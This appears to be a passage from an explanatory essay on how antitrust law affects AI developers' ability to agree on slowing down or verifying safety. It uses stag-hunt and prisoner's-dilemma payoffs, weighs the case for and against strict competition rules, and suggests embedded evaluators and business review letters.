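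A developer risks an antitrust suit by agreeing with a rival to slow down, but not by slowing down alone. In the stag hunt with risks of 50% and 60%, a developer that thinks its rival is 45% likely to be careful chooses Fast and expects a payoff of 29. If an agreement with inspections raised this likelihood to 80%, Careful would have an expected payoff of 42, a gain of 13. But if signing also brought a one-in-three chance of losing a lawsuit over customers' losses of 15, triple damages would make the expected cost 15, and the developer would refuse to sign. With single damages, the expected cost would be 5, and the developer would sign.

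An illegal agreement is also nearly useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because the members need a court to penalise anyone who breaks it, and courts will generally not enforce a contract that violates the Sherman Act. The remaining options are for each developer to announce its own restraint or for a government to impose restraint on all of them. The events of 2026 fit this pattern, from the separate pauses to Amodei's call for legislation in November, although fear of accidents and rivalry between the companies could have produced much the same result.

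There is a good case for keeping the law strict. In the race-to-the-top example, both companies would earn more by agreeing to drop a costly safety practice, but competition stops them. The carmakers' collusion was similar. Developers that met to set a minimum standard could end up setting a maximum, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they had done. Leading companies could also use a pause to protect their position against newcomers.

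The case against strict competition rules is that they keep developers from assuring one another that they will cooperate, even when that assurance is all they need. Developers in a stag hunt don't need a court to enforce their agreement, but they do need to talk, define a breach and check on one another, and their lawyers will warn them about all three. If developers race because they don't trust one another and cause a disaster, their customers suffer too. The warnings also have the greatest effect on companies that take legal advice seriously, which may well be the more careful ones.

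The law could remain strict about prices and release dates while giving developers more freedom to verify one another's safety measures. Embedded evaluators already provide some assurance without an agreement, because each company can admit them separately and let them publish. Developers who want a joint limit on speed could take up Woodward's offer and request a business review letter. They would have to specify the limit, who would check it and when it would end. If their plan also covered prices, customers or ways to keep out new competitors, the department would have good reason to refuse.
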